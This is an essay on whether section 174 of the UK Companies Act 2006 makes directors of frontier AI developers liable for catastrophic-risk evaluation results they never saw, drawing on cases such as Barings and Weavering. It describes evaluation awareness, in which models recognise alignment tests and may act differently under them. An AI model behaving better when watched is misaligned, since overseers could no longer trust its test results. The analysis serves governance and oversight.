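# Directors' duty of care under section 174 of the UK Companies Act 2006 as a model for board liability over frontier AI risk

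## Section 174 and the boards that oversee frontier AI

Section 174 of the UK Companies Act 2006 sets the standard of care, skill and diligence that every company director must meet. Courts turn to it when a company has caused or suffered serious damage and somebody asks whether the directors should have seen it coming. That question now arises for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test those models for the ability to help cause mass harm, but the board sees the results only if somebody sends them.

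Suppose staff at a developer test a new model and find that it can give real help to someone making a biological weapon. An executive judges the finding preliminary and leaves it out of the next board papers. The directors, most of whom have never heard of the test, approve the release. Someone uses the model to make a weapon, and people die. Are the directors who didn't know about the test at fault?

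The answer depends on facts the story leaves out, such as whether the directors knew that tests of this kind took place and whether they had arranged to hear the results. It also depends on whether "at fault" means that a director broke the duty or that someone could hold the director accountable for the breach, since a director can fail badly and never face a claim.

### What a board does

A company's board of directors is legally responsible for managing it, but in a company of any size the board delegates nearly all of that work. It appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves strategy and large commitments, and supervises the managers. Executive directors are also managers. They almost always include the chief executive and often the finance chief. Non-executive directors have no management job and may give the company a few days a month. Most of what they know about it comes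 from papers prepared by the executives they supervise.

Committees exist partly to make boards less dependent on executives for information. A full board has only a few hours to cover all its business, so larger boards give detailed subjects to small groups of directors who report back. An audit committee, usually made up of non-executives, examines the accounts and can question the outside auditors without executives present. Other committees handle pay and appointments, and banks commonly have one for risk. An AI developer could similarly use a committee to let its testers report to the board without going through the executive who wants to release the model.

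Executive and non-executive directors owe the same statutory duties. *AI and Directors' Duties*, a guide for boards of UK companies from the law firm WilmerHale, lists sections 171 to 177 of the Act as binding both, and takes the view that AI neither creates new duties nor alters the old ones. But the duty of care demands more of some directors than others because of how section 174 is worded.

### What section 174 requires

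A director "must exercise reasonable care, skill and diligence". Section 174(2) defines this as the care, skill and diligence of a "reasonably diligent person" who has both the general knowledge, skill and experience that one can fairly expect of anybody performing the director's functions in the company, and the general knowledge, skill and experience that the director actually has. The government's explanatory notes to the Companies Act 2006 call the first limb of this two-limb test objective and the second subjective.

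The objective limb is a minimum for every director, and the subjective limb can raise the standard but not lower it. Take two non-executives on the board of the same developer, a former retail executive and a retired professor of virology. Under the objective limb, both must show the competence that one may reasonably expect of a non-executive at a company that trains frontier models, and the retail executive cannot plead that the technology was always a mystery. Under the subjective limb, the professor must also use what a virologist knows. A table of virology scores that the retail executive might reasonably pass over could be one at which the professor ought to have stopped. (Courts once judged directors by their own abilities alone, which rewarded ignorance.)

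Because the objective limb refers to the director's functions "in relation to the company", the minimum standard depends on the director's role and the company's business. A chief scientist's functions on the board include knowing about the tests. WilmerHale, writing for companies that use AI in customer service or recruitment, reads section 174 as requiring non-executives to have a working understanding of the company's material uses of AI and their risks, but not technical expertise. It would be odd if the law required less of directors whose company makes the model.

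Under section 170(1), directors owe these duties "to the company". In the example, they owed care to the developer, not to the people the weapon killed, which affects who can sue for a breach. Section 172 requires directors to have regard to the long-term consequences of their decisions and the effect of the company's operations on the community, but they must do so in the course of promoting the company's success for the benefit of its members, who in most companies are its shareholders. Section 170 also ties the statutory duties to the judge-made rules they replaced, so judgments from before 2006 still guide the courts.

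### What a catastrophic-risk evaluation contains

A catastrophic-risk evaluation tests whether a model could cause or help cause mass harm, for example through weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. The developer starts from a scenario, sets the level of ability at which the scenario becomes a serious worry, and gathers evidence on whether the model has reached that level. Some evidence comes from tasks that software scores automatically. In expert red teaming, specialists try to extract dangerous help from the model and grade what they get. Uplift trials measure how much better people do with the model's help. The thresholds usually come from the developer's safety framework, its published policy on which risks it tests for and who decides what happens next.

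Developers run most of these tests themselves. Outside testers include METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading systems before and after deployment, according to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Developers publish the results in system cards, which *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, describes as technical reports on how AI systems are developed, evaluated and deployed.

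Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is a fair example. Both names refer to the same model, but Fable has tighter safeguards and Mythos has looser ones for vetted users. The card is more than 200 pages long. It uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the scarce specialists needed to develop a new weapon of that kind. Anthropic's staff ran several of the tests on an earlier version of the model with its safeguards removed, because a model that refuses to answer scores low regardless of its abilities.

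On two long virology tasks the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, where Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. On a set of virology questions with images it scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. Human judges were more divided. They rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could supply). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of CB-2 and, as a precaution, applied the protections for CB-1.

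A director who wanted a yes or no answer would have to work to find one. In the executive summary, Anthropic judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities" and holds its judgement on the weapons thresholds "with some uncertainty". Thirteen pages later, the company finds it "difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold". The difference is small, and the summary errs on the side of caution. But a summary could as easily understate the risk, and a director who read only the summary would not know.

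### Why a careful reader can still be misled

One test in the September card measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that assemble into a dangerous virus and get past the screening at companies that make DNA to order. The model met every criterion for only one pathogen out of ten, but this offers limited reassurance because Anthropic doubts the grading, which may fail designs that would work and pass designs that would not. Anthropic plans to retire the test.

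When Anthropic tested how well the model could run an online influence campaign, a version without safeguards scored in the range that the company associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between strong models, and because the targets were simulated people. That judgement is defensible. A board paper that recorded the result only as "inconclusive" would also be accurate, but the directors would not learn from it that the score had reached the worrying range.

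Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgment even when the measurements are good. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card for the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) called such decisions "ultimately a function of vibes". He agreed that the model fell short of CB-2, but wanted to know what higher number would have changed the answer. He thought Anthropic had decided wrongly on a separate threshold, for AI that dramatically speeds up research. METR had recently estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Two months earlier, in the September card, Anthropic had justified its decision on this threshold partly by the absence of a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. A director who saw only the conclusion would not know how close the company was to the threshold,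 or that informed people disagreed about whether it had been crossed.

It also matters how much the tester could see. METR (2026) based its summary for the Mythos 5.2 card on access to the model and some information from Anthropic. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR refers readers to a later assessment based on much more internal information. Both documents are honest, but a director given only the summary in the card would have the one based on less information.

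A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Anthropic announced the 5.2 models on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

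That figure does not show that the models changed their behaviour, because a model can consider that it may be in a test and still act as it otherwise would. AISI warned in an earlier study that models which recognise a test may behave differently, making the results unreliable. Every model in that study could reliably tell the institute's test scenarios from real use when prompted to do so.

Anthropic's investigators tried to get closer to the effect of evaluation awareness on behaviour by examining the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during automated behaviour tests. In 43% of the transcripts, they found awareness of being tested connected to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the card offers little or no estimate of whether this awareness made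 the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

A finding of "no serious misbehaviour" is weaker evidence when the model has detected signs that it is being tested, and how much weaker is unknown. Besides reading the report, the board would therefore need someone who understands the tests to explain how far to trust them, and the directors would need to know enough to ask for that explanation.

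### Which boards section 174 governs

The law of the place where a company is registered generally governs its directors' duties, wherever its offices or customers are. Under that rule, section 174 applies to few of the boards that oversee frontier AI.

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. A Delaware non-profit controls OpenAI's operating company. Meta has long been an ordinary Delaware corporation, Elon Musk's xAI began as a Nevada corporation, and Mistral AI is a French company.

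Google DeepMind is a partial exception. Its UK company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, is a private company on the English register. Google bought it in 2014, and it now belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet, a Delaware corporation. The English company's directors owe it the section 174 duty in full. Alphabet's board has the final say over the group and owes its duties under Delaware law. Alphabet does not take on the English duties merely by instructing the subsidiary's directors. Under the 2006 Act, someone whose instructions a board habitually follows can be a "shadow director", but section 251 exempts a parent company from the general duties where that is the only ground.

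American developers can also have English subsidiaries, and the directors owe those subsidiaries the same duty. But a local subsidiary's board seldom decides whether to train or release an AI model, so the duty mostly applies to smaller decisions. If the executive in the example worked for OpenAI or Anthropic, an English court asked to judge the parent company's directors would look to Delaware law. Section 174 is therefore useful mainly as a model, a short and well-tested standard to compare with the rules that bind the parent companies' boards. It applies directly to the directors of DeepMind Technologies Limited and any other English companies the developers own.

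## The two limbs of the test: a common minimum and a personal standard

For most of the history of English company law, a director who understood nothing of the business ran less legal risk than one who understood it well. Section 174 rules that out. The personal standard in its test goes back at least to 1911. The common minimum is the newer part. It comes from an insolvency statute of 1986, and judges were applying it in general company law well before Parliament put it in section 174.

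### How the test was built

The courts once demanded little of directors. The Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission for England and Wales illustrated this in a joint 1998 consultation paper with the case of the Marquis of Bute, who became president of a Cardiff savings bank when he was six months old and attended one board meeting in 39 years. A claim against him failed in 1892. In 1911 Neville J, a High Court judge, held that a man could manage a rubber company "in complete ignorance of everything connected with rubber" without being liable for the resulting mistakes, but that a director who knew the rubber trade had to give the company the benefit of that knowledge.

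Re City Equitable Fire Insurance (1925) became the standard summary of the old law. The company lost about £1.2 million through failed investments and the fraud of its chairman, Gerard Lee Bevan, and its liquidator sued the other directors for negligence. Romer J drew three propositions from the earlier cases. A director had to show only the skill reasonably expected of someone with the same knowledge and experience, so the director of a life insurer did not promise the skill of an actuary or a doctor. A director did not have to attend to the company continuously, but ought to go to board meetings when reasonably able. A director could trust an official to do honestly what the board could properly leave to that official, unless there were grounds for suspicion.

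The case only partly deserves its reputation for leniency. Arsalidou (2003), in *To be Active or Inactive*, notes that Romer J did find directors negligent, and that they escaped paying because the company's constitution excused them. According to Farrar (2011), in *Issues of Classification, Solvency and Business Judgment*, such clauses have since become unlawful, and the case's rule on attendance was stricter than earlier law. Arsalidou traces liability for idleness back to 1742, when a court held all fifty committee-men of the Charitable Corporation liable after a loss of about £350,000, although forty-five of them had only left the business to the other five. The old courts were inconsistent about directors who stayed away, and they never set a minimum level of skill for directors who attended every meeting but understood nothing of what was discussed.

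That minimum arrived with section 214 of the Insolvency Act 1986, on "wrongful trading". A court can order directors to contribute to a failed company's assets if they let it carry on when they knew, or ought to have concluded, that it had no reasonable prospect of avoiding insolvent liquidation. Under section 214(4), what a director should have known or found out, concluded and done is judged by comparison with a "reasonably diligent person". The subsection describes that person in two limbs, which Parliament later copied almost word for word into section 174. Under section 214(5), a director's functions include those "which he does not carry out but which have been entrusted to him".

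Section 214 applies only to companies that have failed. In Norman v Theodore Goddard, reported in 1992, Hoffmann J accepted without hearing argument that subsection (4) also stated the ordinary duty of care. The director was a chartered surveyor with no knowledge of company law. He had relied on a senior solicitor who administered the company's property and turned out to be stealing from it. Hoffmann J held that the director was entitled to rely on the solicitor, whose conduct had not given him sufficient cause for concern.

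Re D'Jan of London (1993) was less favourable to directors. Mr D'Jan's insurance broker filled in a proposal form for the company, and Mr D'Jan signed it unread. The form wrongly stated that he had never been a director of a company that went into liquidation. After a fire destroyed £174,000 of stock, the insurer refused to pay because of the error. The company went into insolvent liquidation owing its creditors about £500,000, and the liquidators sued Mr D'Jan.

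Mr D'Jan's barrister argued that busy directors sign forms without reading them. Hoffmann, by now a Court of Appeal judge sitting in the High Court, agreed that they do but held that it was still negligent. He said a director might be excused from reading sixty pages of "turgid legal prose" if a solicitor vouched for them. But the form Mr D'Jan signed had only a few simple questions, and he was the best person to answer them. He failed both limbs of the test, although the court reduced his liability because he had acted honestly and had mostly been risking his own money.

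The distinction between the form and the sixty pages applies easily to an AI developer. A 200-page system card is closer to the sixty pages of legal prose, and a director may well leave much of it to others. A two-page summary of the weapons results, with a line asking the board to approve release, is closer to the form.

Other judges followed D'Jan. According to CMS's *Liabilities of non-executive directors*, Langley J stated the same test for non-executives when the insurer Equitable Life sued its former board. Parliament then modelled section 174 on section 214, as the explanatory notes to the *Companies Act 2006* confirm.

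### Three possible standards

The choice was more open than that sequence suggests. *Company Directors* (1999), the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's report following the 1998 consultation, compared three standards that Parliament might enact. The Commissions, public bodies that propose law reform, mostly wanted to restate directors' duties as they stood. Care and skill was the only core duty whose content they had considered changing.

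Under a purely subjective test, a court would compare the director with a reasonable person who had the same knowledge and experience. The argument for it is that management is not a profession, since nobody needs a qualification to become a director, and a company may want someone for a quality unconnected with business, knowing what that person lacks. Against this, the Commissions noted that much of business requires specialised skill, that people who agree to provide services normally owe an objective standard, especially if they are paid, and that Australia, Canada, Germany and the United States already expected directors to be reasonably competent. Several respondents to the consultation added that the public has an interest in at least a minimum standard after appointment because nobody checks beforehand whether a person is fit to be a director, a point that bears directly on AI developers.

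A purely objective test would compare every director with a reasonable person in the same position and ignore any special expertise. Its few supporters worried mainly that a two-limb test would deter non-executives. But under a purely objective test, a company that appointed someone for a particular skill would have no complaint if that person failed to use it.

The Commissions preferred the two-limb test, as did the vast majority of those who responded, including the Institute of Directors. They favoured it on grounds of fairness and practicality. The courts had more than twelve years' experience of section 214, and a director would face one standard throughout the company's life instead of a new one as insolvency approached. Support was weaker among the directors surveyed, about half of whom favoured the two-limb test, while just under a third wanted the subjective one. Those surveyed were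 significantly more likely to support the subjective test in companies where the directors held most of the shares, though a majority even there chose the two-limb test.

An owner who runs a company badly is largely wasting their own money, which is presumably why those directors saw less need for a minimum standard. Few frontier developers are owned by the people who run them, and their directors are responsible for billions of other people's money.

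### How much a non-specialist must understand

The objective limb varies with the job, so a finance director must show the competence expected of a finance director, even if the person in the post lacks it. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission asked for the standard to reflect the individual director's functions and the company's circumstances, including its size and type. Hoffmann had made a similar point in a case arising from the collapse of Robert Maxwell's business empire, saying that how far a director must take part depends on how the business is organised and the part that director could reasonably be expected to play.

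None of this settles how technical the minimum is. The most useful case on that question is Re Continental Assurance, which the High Court decided in 2001 after a 72-day trial. *Wrongful trading* (Walters, 2001) describes it in detail. Continental was a small insurer that lost heavily on travel policies and went into liquidation in March 1992. The liquidators sued the former managing director and several non-executives under section 214, which uses the same test, arguing that the directors should have stopped trading in July 1991.

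The accounts the board saw in July 1991 showed net assets of about £4.5 million. The liquidators' experts said that proper accounting would have reduced this by more than £5 million, making the company insolvent. Part of the dispute was about claims "incurred but not reported", which arise from accidents that have happened but that customers have not yet reported to the insurer. An insurer has to set money aside for these claims without knowing how many there are.

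Park J held that the directors were not liable, and that he would have reached the same result even if the company had been insolvent that July. He judged them as "intelligent laymen". In his view, a lay director of an insurer should understand the basic accounting principles of the trade, including the idea of unreported claims, and should be able to read the company's accounts, discuss them and ask the finance director and auditors sensible questions. Expecting an expert's command of insurance accounting would have set the standard too high. These directors had asked whether the company could properly go on trading, ordered a detailed appraisal of its finances, and sought assurances at every meeting during the crisis that it was still solvent.

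An earlier case involving the same insurer, *In Re Continental Assurance Co of London Plc* (1996), went the other way. The judge disqualified a director, barring him from company boards for a period, for gross incompetence in not reading the company's accounts. Together the two cases define the minimum fairly well. A director may miss a flaw that only a specialist would find, but must have read the material and understood it as a capable outsider would.

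No English court appears to have applied Continental to an AI developer, but a model may have abilities that testers have not yet drawn out, just as an insurer has liabilities from claims that nobody has yet reported. By analogy, a lay director should know that such abilities can exist, and should ask how hard the testers looked for them and whether they tested a version without safeguards. The director need not know how to build a better test. On this reading, the minimum requires a good deal more than general business sense, but a person willing to spend some days learning could meet it.

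A court may find it harder to set the common minimum for directors of frontier developers than for Continental's. Continental's directors worked in an old industry with auditors, accounting rules and a regulator's solvency margin, so Park J could say with some confidence what a competent outsider would know. Farrar doubts that company directors in general share any body of knowledge that could support a single standard of skill. Directors of frontier developers share even less, since the tests used on AI models change every few months. A judge would have to work out the minimum from expert witnesses and the practice of comparable boards, and it could be low if most boards ask few questions.

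The test also applies to one director at a time. Farrar argues that a company needs a skilful board more than it needs skilful individuals, since different members bring different strengths. If a developer's board consists of nine intelligent laymen who prepare carefully and ask sensible questions, all nine may meet the objective limb even though none of them can tell a strong evaluation from a weak one. A claimant could argue that a reasonable board would have recruited an expert member or hired an expert adviser, and that each director should have pressed for this. That is harder to prove than a director's failure to read the papers.

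### What an expert must add

Dorchester Finance v Stebbing shows how much a director's own background can matter. Foster J decided the case in 1977, though it was not reported until 1989. The company, a lender, had three directors, but in practice Mr Stebbing ran it. The other two, non-executives with accounting experience, signed blank cheques for him to countersign and use. The company sued all three for its losses. Foster J held them all negligent, saw no difference in principle between executive and non-executive directors, and refused to excuse any of them on the ground that they had acted honestly and reasonably.

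He did all this under the older law, which set no objective minimum of skill. A director had to show the skill that one could expect from a person with that director's knowledge, and the care that an ordinary person would take over their own affairs. Accountants know that a signed blank cheque can be misused. One could object that everybody else knows it too, so the non-executives would have lost on ordinary care alone, whatever their training. Their expertise mattered more to their remaining excuse, that the danger was not obvious, which is hard to believe from an accountant.

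The case also supports the academic lawyer Christopher Riley's 1999 argument in the *Modern Law Review* for an "onerous but subjective" standard. A court can accept a director's abilities as they are and still insist that the director use all of them, even though the best-known subjective cases were lax. A demanding subjective test would have caught the Marquis of Bute, who attended only one board meeting, because attending more required no special skill. Such a test is also fair, since directors are blamed only for failing to do what they could have done, and shareholders who knowingly elect a director with limited talents have little ground to complain about those limits.

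Under Riley's standard, a chief executive who wanted little scrutiny could fill the board with people unable to follow a technical paper, and they would all be blameless as long as they tried hard. Shareholder consent is a reasonable answer in a firm like Mr D'Jan's, where he held 99 of the 100 shares and his wife held the other, but a weak one in a company with thousands of investors who never interviewed the directors. Under the objective limb, trying hard is not enough, because anyone who accepts a seat is answerable for the competence that goes with it.

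Both limbs of section 174 refer to "general" knowledge, skill and experience, so a lawyer for an expert director might argue that the test excludes special knowledge such as virology or machine learning. The argument is unlikely to succeed. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission recommended a test similar to section 214(4), which also uses the word "general", because they thought it fair that a director with special expertise "should be bound to exercise it".

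The subjective limb refers to the knowledge that the director "has", a word that matters more in a field that moves quickly. A researcher who left the laboratory in 2021 is judged on what they know now, together with whatever the objective limb requires. The law does not oblige them to stay at the front of the field.

### The fear of driving good people away

Judges have long worried that the threat of liability will deter people from taking office. In a nineteenth-century case about a coal-mining company, Arsalidou recounts, the judge complained that the courts had pressed honest trustees so hard that few people would now accept the office unpaid. Park J said much the same in Continental, remarking that if the non-executives had to pay millions, "it is hard to imagine any well-advised person ever agreeing to accept appointment". Some respondents to the 1998 consultation thought a two-limb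 test would discourage non-executives from taking office or make them too cautious once there.

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission replied that the test already allows for a director being non-executive and that insurance was available. The Scottish Law Commission had reported premiums approaching £300 million in Britain in 1997, though it conceded that insurance might encourage claims. The Commissions also cited interviews suggesting that writing the test into statute would probably not bring more lawsuits from institutional shareholders, and a survey that found no particular concern among directors. Continental ended with no order against anyone.

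The survey is decent evidence of how directors felt in the late 1990s but weak evidence about deterrence. It could reach only people who were already directors, not those who would have been good directors but had declined, and the test had been in use for only a few years.

The objection is stronger for AI developers, because the subjective limb demands the most from the directors with the most relevant knowledge, and few people understand catastrophic-risk evaluations well enough to challenge them. A virologist with a university post and no need of the money might reasonably decline a seat that exposes her to more liability than the retired banker beside her. A purely objective test would remove that difference, but it would also let her stay silent about something she had noticed. The two-limb test does not require her to know more than she does, however, and reading a table in her own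 field would take her little effort. If the risk still put her off, the company could insure her, pay her more or give her staff, and it would lose less by doing so than by going without her.

Over-caution is also a different worry here than it was in 1999, when its cost was lost business. A board that hesitates before releasing a model with possible weapons uses may lose business too, but a standard of care for such a board is meant to produce some of that hesitation.

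### The committee chair who never does the job

The minimum in section 174(2)(a) refers to "the functions carried out by the director in relation to the company". Section 214(4) has nearly the same phrase, but section 214(5) extends it to functions that the company entrusted to the director and the director never performed. The 2006 Act has no equivalent extension.

Suppose a developer sets up a safety committee to review evaluations before each release and appoints a non-executive director to chair it, but she never calls a meeting. The developer then releases a model with a dangerous ability that the committee would have found. On a literal reading of section 174(2)(a), she could argue that she never carried out the functions of a safety chair, so the court should compare her with an ordinary non-executive, who would not have reviewed evaluations. Her inaction would then lower the minimum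 standard she had to meet.

If the company had collapsed and the claim were for wrongful trading, section 214(5) would defeat the argument. Some who answered the 1998 consultation saw nothing incoherent in a different duty as insolvency approached, but a number of others wanted the same test as in section 214(4), to avoid two overlapping but different duties. Leaving an equivalent of section 214(5) out of section 174 reintroduced a small difference of that kind. The Commissions had described the test in terms of a person "in the same position as the director", which would have covered a neglected job more naturally.

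She would probably lose anyway. The closest precedent is City Equitable, where two directors sat on the board's finance committee but left its work entirely to the highly regarded chairman. Romer J considered this a breach "however reasonable and however safe it might have seemed to the directors", and only the clause in the company's constitution saved them. Courts can still use that reasoning, because section 170 requires them to interpret the statutory duties in the light of the older rules. It would be strange if directors breached the duty in 1925 by leaving a committee's work to a trusted colleague, but a chair who assigned such work to nobody did not breach it today.

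The explanatory notes to the *Companies Act 2006* also help. They paraphrase the objective limb as the standard of a person "carrying out the same functions as the director", omitting the words about functions the director has carried out, and they give section 214 as the model. The notes can guide interpretation but are not law. Hoffmann's remark in the Maxwell case about the part that one could reasonably expect a director to play supports the same reading, but it was made in passing and did not decide the case.

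More recent judges have been hard on committee chairs. CMS's *Delegation or abdication?* (2005) describes the three-year disqualification of a senior non-executive at Finelist plc who chaired its audit committee and failed to deal properly with serious allegations about financial irregularities and the finance director's conduct. The legal question was whether he was unfit to be a director, not whether he had breached his duty of care. He had also received the allegations, whereas the hypothetical safety chair never put herself in a position to receive anything.

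Section 174 requires diligence as well as skill, so the simplest answer may not depend on the definition of functions. A director who accepts a job and then ignores it has failed in diligence, whatever level of knowledge the court attributes to her. The gap in the definition would matter more if the safety chair had held a few meetings and run them badly. The court would then have to decide how much a safety chair should understand about evaluations, which depends on whether it compares her with other safety chairs or with other non-executives. Anyone who copies section 174 into a rule for AI boards should also copy section 214(5), which avoids this argument in one sentence.

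### A researcher and a former minister on the same board

Suppose a developer's non-executive directors include a machine-learning researcher and a former government minister. Both receive a board paper on a test of whether a new model could run an online influence campaign. The paper describes the result as "inconclusive" and recommends releasing the model.

The objective limb requires the same of the minister and the researcher. Both must read the paper, know that an inconclusive result is not a pass, and ask why the testers could not reach a conclusion and what score the model got. Both must also be able to follow the accounts, since the company spends billions on computing. A career in politics or research does not excuse them from any of this.

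Under the subjective limb, their duties differ. The researcher knows that "inconclusive" can conceal a very high score when a test is saturated, so she ought to ask whether that happened here and explain to the others what it would mean. The minister has fought elections and read security briefings, so he ought to ask whether simulated voters behave like real ones. He has also seen enough official submissions to notice when a mild adjective is used to obscure bad news.

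Suppose that both of them do ask, and the head of testing assures them that the scale has room to spare and that the model scored in the middle of it. A chart in the paper's appendix shows otherwise to anyone who can read it. The minister is much like the directors of Continental, who asked the people who should have known and accepted a plausible answer. The researcher hears the same answer and votes the same way, but she may have broken her duty because she could have read the chart. She would have been wise to ask, before accepting the seat, for the raw results and direct access to the people who produce them.

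## What a director ought to know and find out

A director who never receives a paper can argue that nobody told them. English courts do not accept this as a complete defence, but their reason is not obvious from section 174, because the "knowledge" it mentions is not knowledge of facts.

### Competence and facts

The "general knowledge" in section 174(2) means competence, such as knowing how to read a balance sheet or what a weapons evaluation is for. Even a highly competent director may not know that a particular model did alarmingly well on a particular test, and nothing in section 174 treats the director as knowing it.

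Section 214(4) of the Insolvency Act, the wrongful trading provision that supplied the two-limb test, covers the facts that a director "ought to know or ascertain". A court judges the director as if they had known whatever a reasonable person in the same position would have found out, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. In 2024 the High Court found former directors of the department-store chain BHS liable for wrongful trading. Mondaq's *The importance of directors knowledge in establishing the largest ever wrongful trading* explains that both main claims depended on when the directors knew, or ought to have known, that the company was beyond saving, which the court named the "Knowledge Condition".

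Parliament left section 174 without any wording on the facts a director ought to know or find out. A court therefore has to deal with a director's ignorance through the requirement of diligence, which includes making inquiries. If a reasonably diligent director in the same position would have asked for the test results, failing to ask is the breach, and the court need not treat the director as having known the results.

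Suppose a non-executive director at a frontier developer never asks whether anyone has tested a new model for weapons uses, and staff have a worrying result that they have not reported to the board. Under a constructive knowledge rule, a court could treat him as having seen the result when he voted for release. Under section 174, the accusation is milder and easier to prove: he should have asked. It would hold even if the result had been reassuring, although his failure to ask would then have caused the company no loss.

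### The three Barings directors

The leading statement of the duty to inquire comes from the collapse in February 1995 of Barings, then the oldest investment bank in the UK. Nick Leeson, a trader at its Singapore subsidiary, was supposed to be running a "switching" business, buying futures contracts on one exchange and selling the same contracts on another to profit from small differences in price. Done properly, this carries little risk because the two positions cancel out. Leeson reported profits that made up a substantial part of the group's total, but he had lost about £827 million. The Dutch group ING bought the bank for £1.

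The University of Zurich's *Directors' Duties*, a teaching case study, lists the failures the High Court found. Leeson controlled both the front office, which made the trades, and the back office, which recorded and settled them, so London's reports on his trading came from Leeson himself. Nobody objectively assessed his trading, although the profits were unusually high. He repeatedly asked London for money, about £300 million in all, and nobody challenged or investigated the requests.

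Three directors contested their disqualification. None had known about the losses, but each had a question to ask as part of his job. Ronald Baker was Leeson's product manager and should have asked how a low-risk trade could make so much money. Anthony Gamby ran settlements, the department that handles payment for trades, and was well placed to ask what the money going to Singapore was for. Andrew Tuckey, the deputy chairman, needed to ask whether the managers below him understood the business they were supervising. Jonathan Parker J found that Baker had not made "any serious attempt" to do his management job, criticised Gamby for a "culpable degree of inactivity" and described Tuckey's conduct as "non-management". He barred Baker from company boards for six years, Gamby for five and Tuckey for four.

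The case note *In Re Barings Plc, Secretary of State for Trade and Industry* quotes at length from the judgment, in which the judge set out three propositions. Directors have, individually and as a group, "a continuing duty to acquire and maintain" enough understanding of the company's business to do their jobs properly. They may delegate tasks to people below them and trust those people's competence and honesty to a reasonable extent, but they must still supervise the work. No universal rule can fix how much supervision they owe, which depends on the facts, including the director's role.

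Directors must understand the business before anything goes wrong. The older rule in *In Re City Equitable Fire Insurance Company Limited* let a director trust an official "in the absence of grounds for suspicion", which suggests that a director may wait for a warning. But Leeson's profits were a warning to the Barings directors, who could recognise it only if they knew that switching should not make that much money. Similarly, a director who does not know that an AI model can recognise when it is being tested will see nothing odd in a perfect score for good behaviour.

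Jonathan Parker J judged each director in the job he actually held. He refused to consider whether an incompetent director might have done an easier job well, which he called the "lowest common denominator" approach. He also thought higher pay usually brings greater responsibilities, which could matter to a non-executive director holding valuable shares in an AI developer.

Barings was a disqualification case, and the Court of Appeal pointed out in *In re Barings plc (No 5)* (2000) that a breach of duty is neither necessary nor sufficient for unfitness. Disqualification cases are therefore an imperfect guide to section 174, but courts have also relied on the three propositions elsewhere, as the Court of Appeal did in a 2013 damages claim.

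### How far a director can trust a colleague

That claim arose from a hedge fund called the Macro, managed by an English company, Weavering Capital. The managers sold the fund to investors as low-risk and easy to turn into cash. It lost money almost from the start, and Weavering's founder, Magnus Peterson, hid the losses using swaps (contracts in which two parties exchange interest payments) with a worthless company he controlled. When investors asked for their money back after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the fund's largest reported assets were four of these swaps, with a stated value of US$637 million.

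Charanpreet Dabhia, the director who marketed the fund, said he was not an investment manager and had honestly relied on Peterson. But according to the Court of Appeal's *Weavering Capital (UK) Ltd & Ors v Dabhia & Anor* (2013), he knew that the swaps made up a large part of the fund, that deals with related companies were a serious concern, and that Peterson had promised to make no more of them. He never asked who was on the other side of the swaps. His barrister argued that Peterson was a charismatic liar who had fooled many people, that Dabhia had been only 27 when he joined, and that the trial judge had used hindsight. The appeal judges rejected these arguments, holding that if Dabhia had probed, he would have seen that Peterson's explanations did not make sense. They upheld an order that made him liable, jointly with three others, for US$450 million.

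Proudman J, the trial judge, had found that Dabhia's understanding of Peterson's activities was "foggy". Dabhia wanted this to count in his favour, but she treated it as part of the breach. It was "no answer" that he had not applied his mind to the question. Russell-Cooke's *Ignorance isn't bliss* points out that he did not need Peterson's expertise. He needed only enough understanding to ask an obvious question and recognise a bad reply.

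Peterson's wife Amanda, also a director, had a more careful defence, which Proudman J considered in the High Court case *Weavering Capital (UK) Ltd & Anor v Peterson & Ors*. Her barrister argued that she could be liable only if she had seen a red flag, meaning a fact that would make a reasonable director stop trusting what they are told and ask questions. He said she had seen none and had every reason to feel safe, because auditors, an outside administrator, a compliance officer, stockbrokers and the investors had all looked at the fund without raising concerns.

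But Mrs Peterson had never asked what the auditors and the administrator were supposed to check. She had approved the strategy even though she knew that the swaps were with her husband's company, that the company had few assets, and that the material sent to investors did not mention the swaps. Proudman J held her liable too, and rejected the idea that she could escape liability because her role was limited and nothing had alerted her to a problem. The test was whether she had learned enough about the business to do her job.

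Many AI developers publish the names of outside organisations that have tested their models. A board can reasonably rely on this testing only if it knows what each organisation tested and how much access that organisation had.

The Finelist case of 2005 is an example of both reasonable and unreasonable trust in the same company. Brian North, who chaired the audit committee, received a three-year ban. Subsidiaries of Finelist, a car parts supplier, practised "cheque kiting", writing each other matching cheques so that the same money appeared in two accounts for the few days the cheques took to clear. At one point this created £16 million of false credit a day. Paul Reeve, the new chief operating officer, heard from managers that the finance director was manipulating the results, and took the allegations to North.

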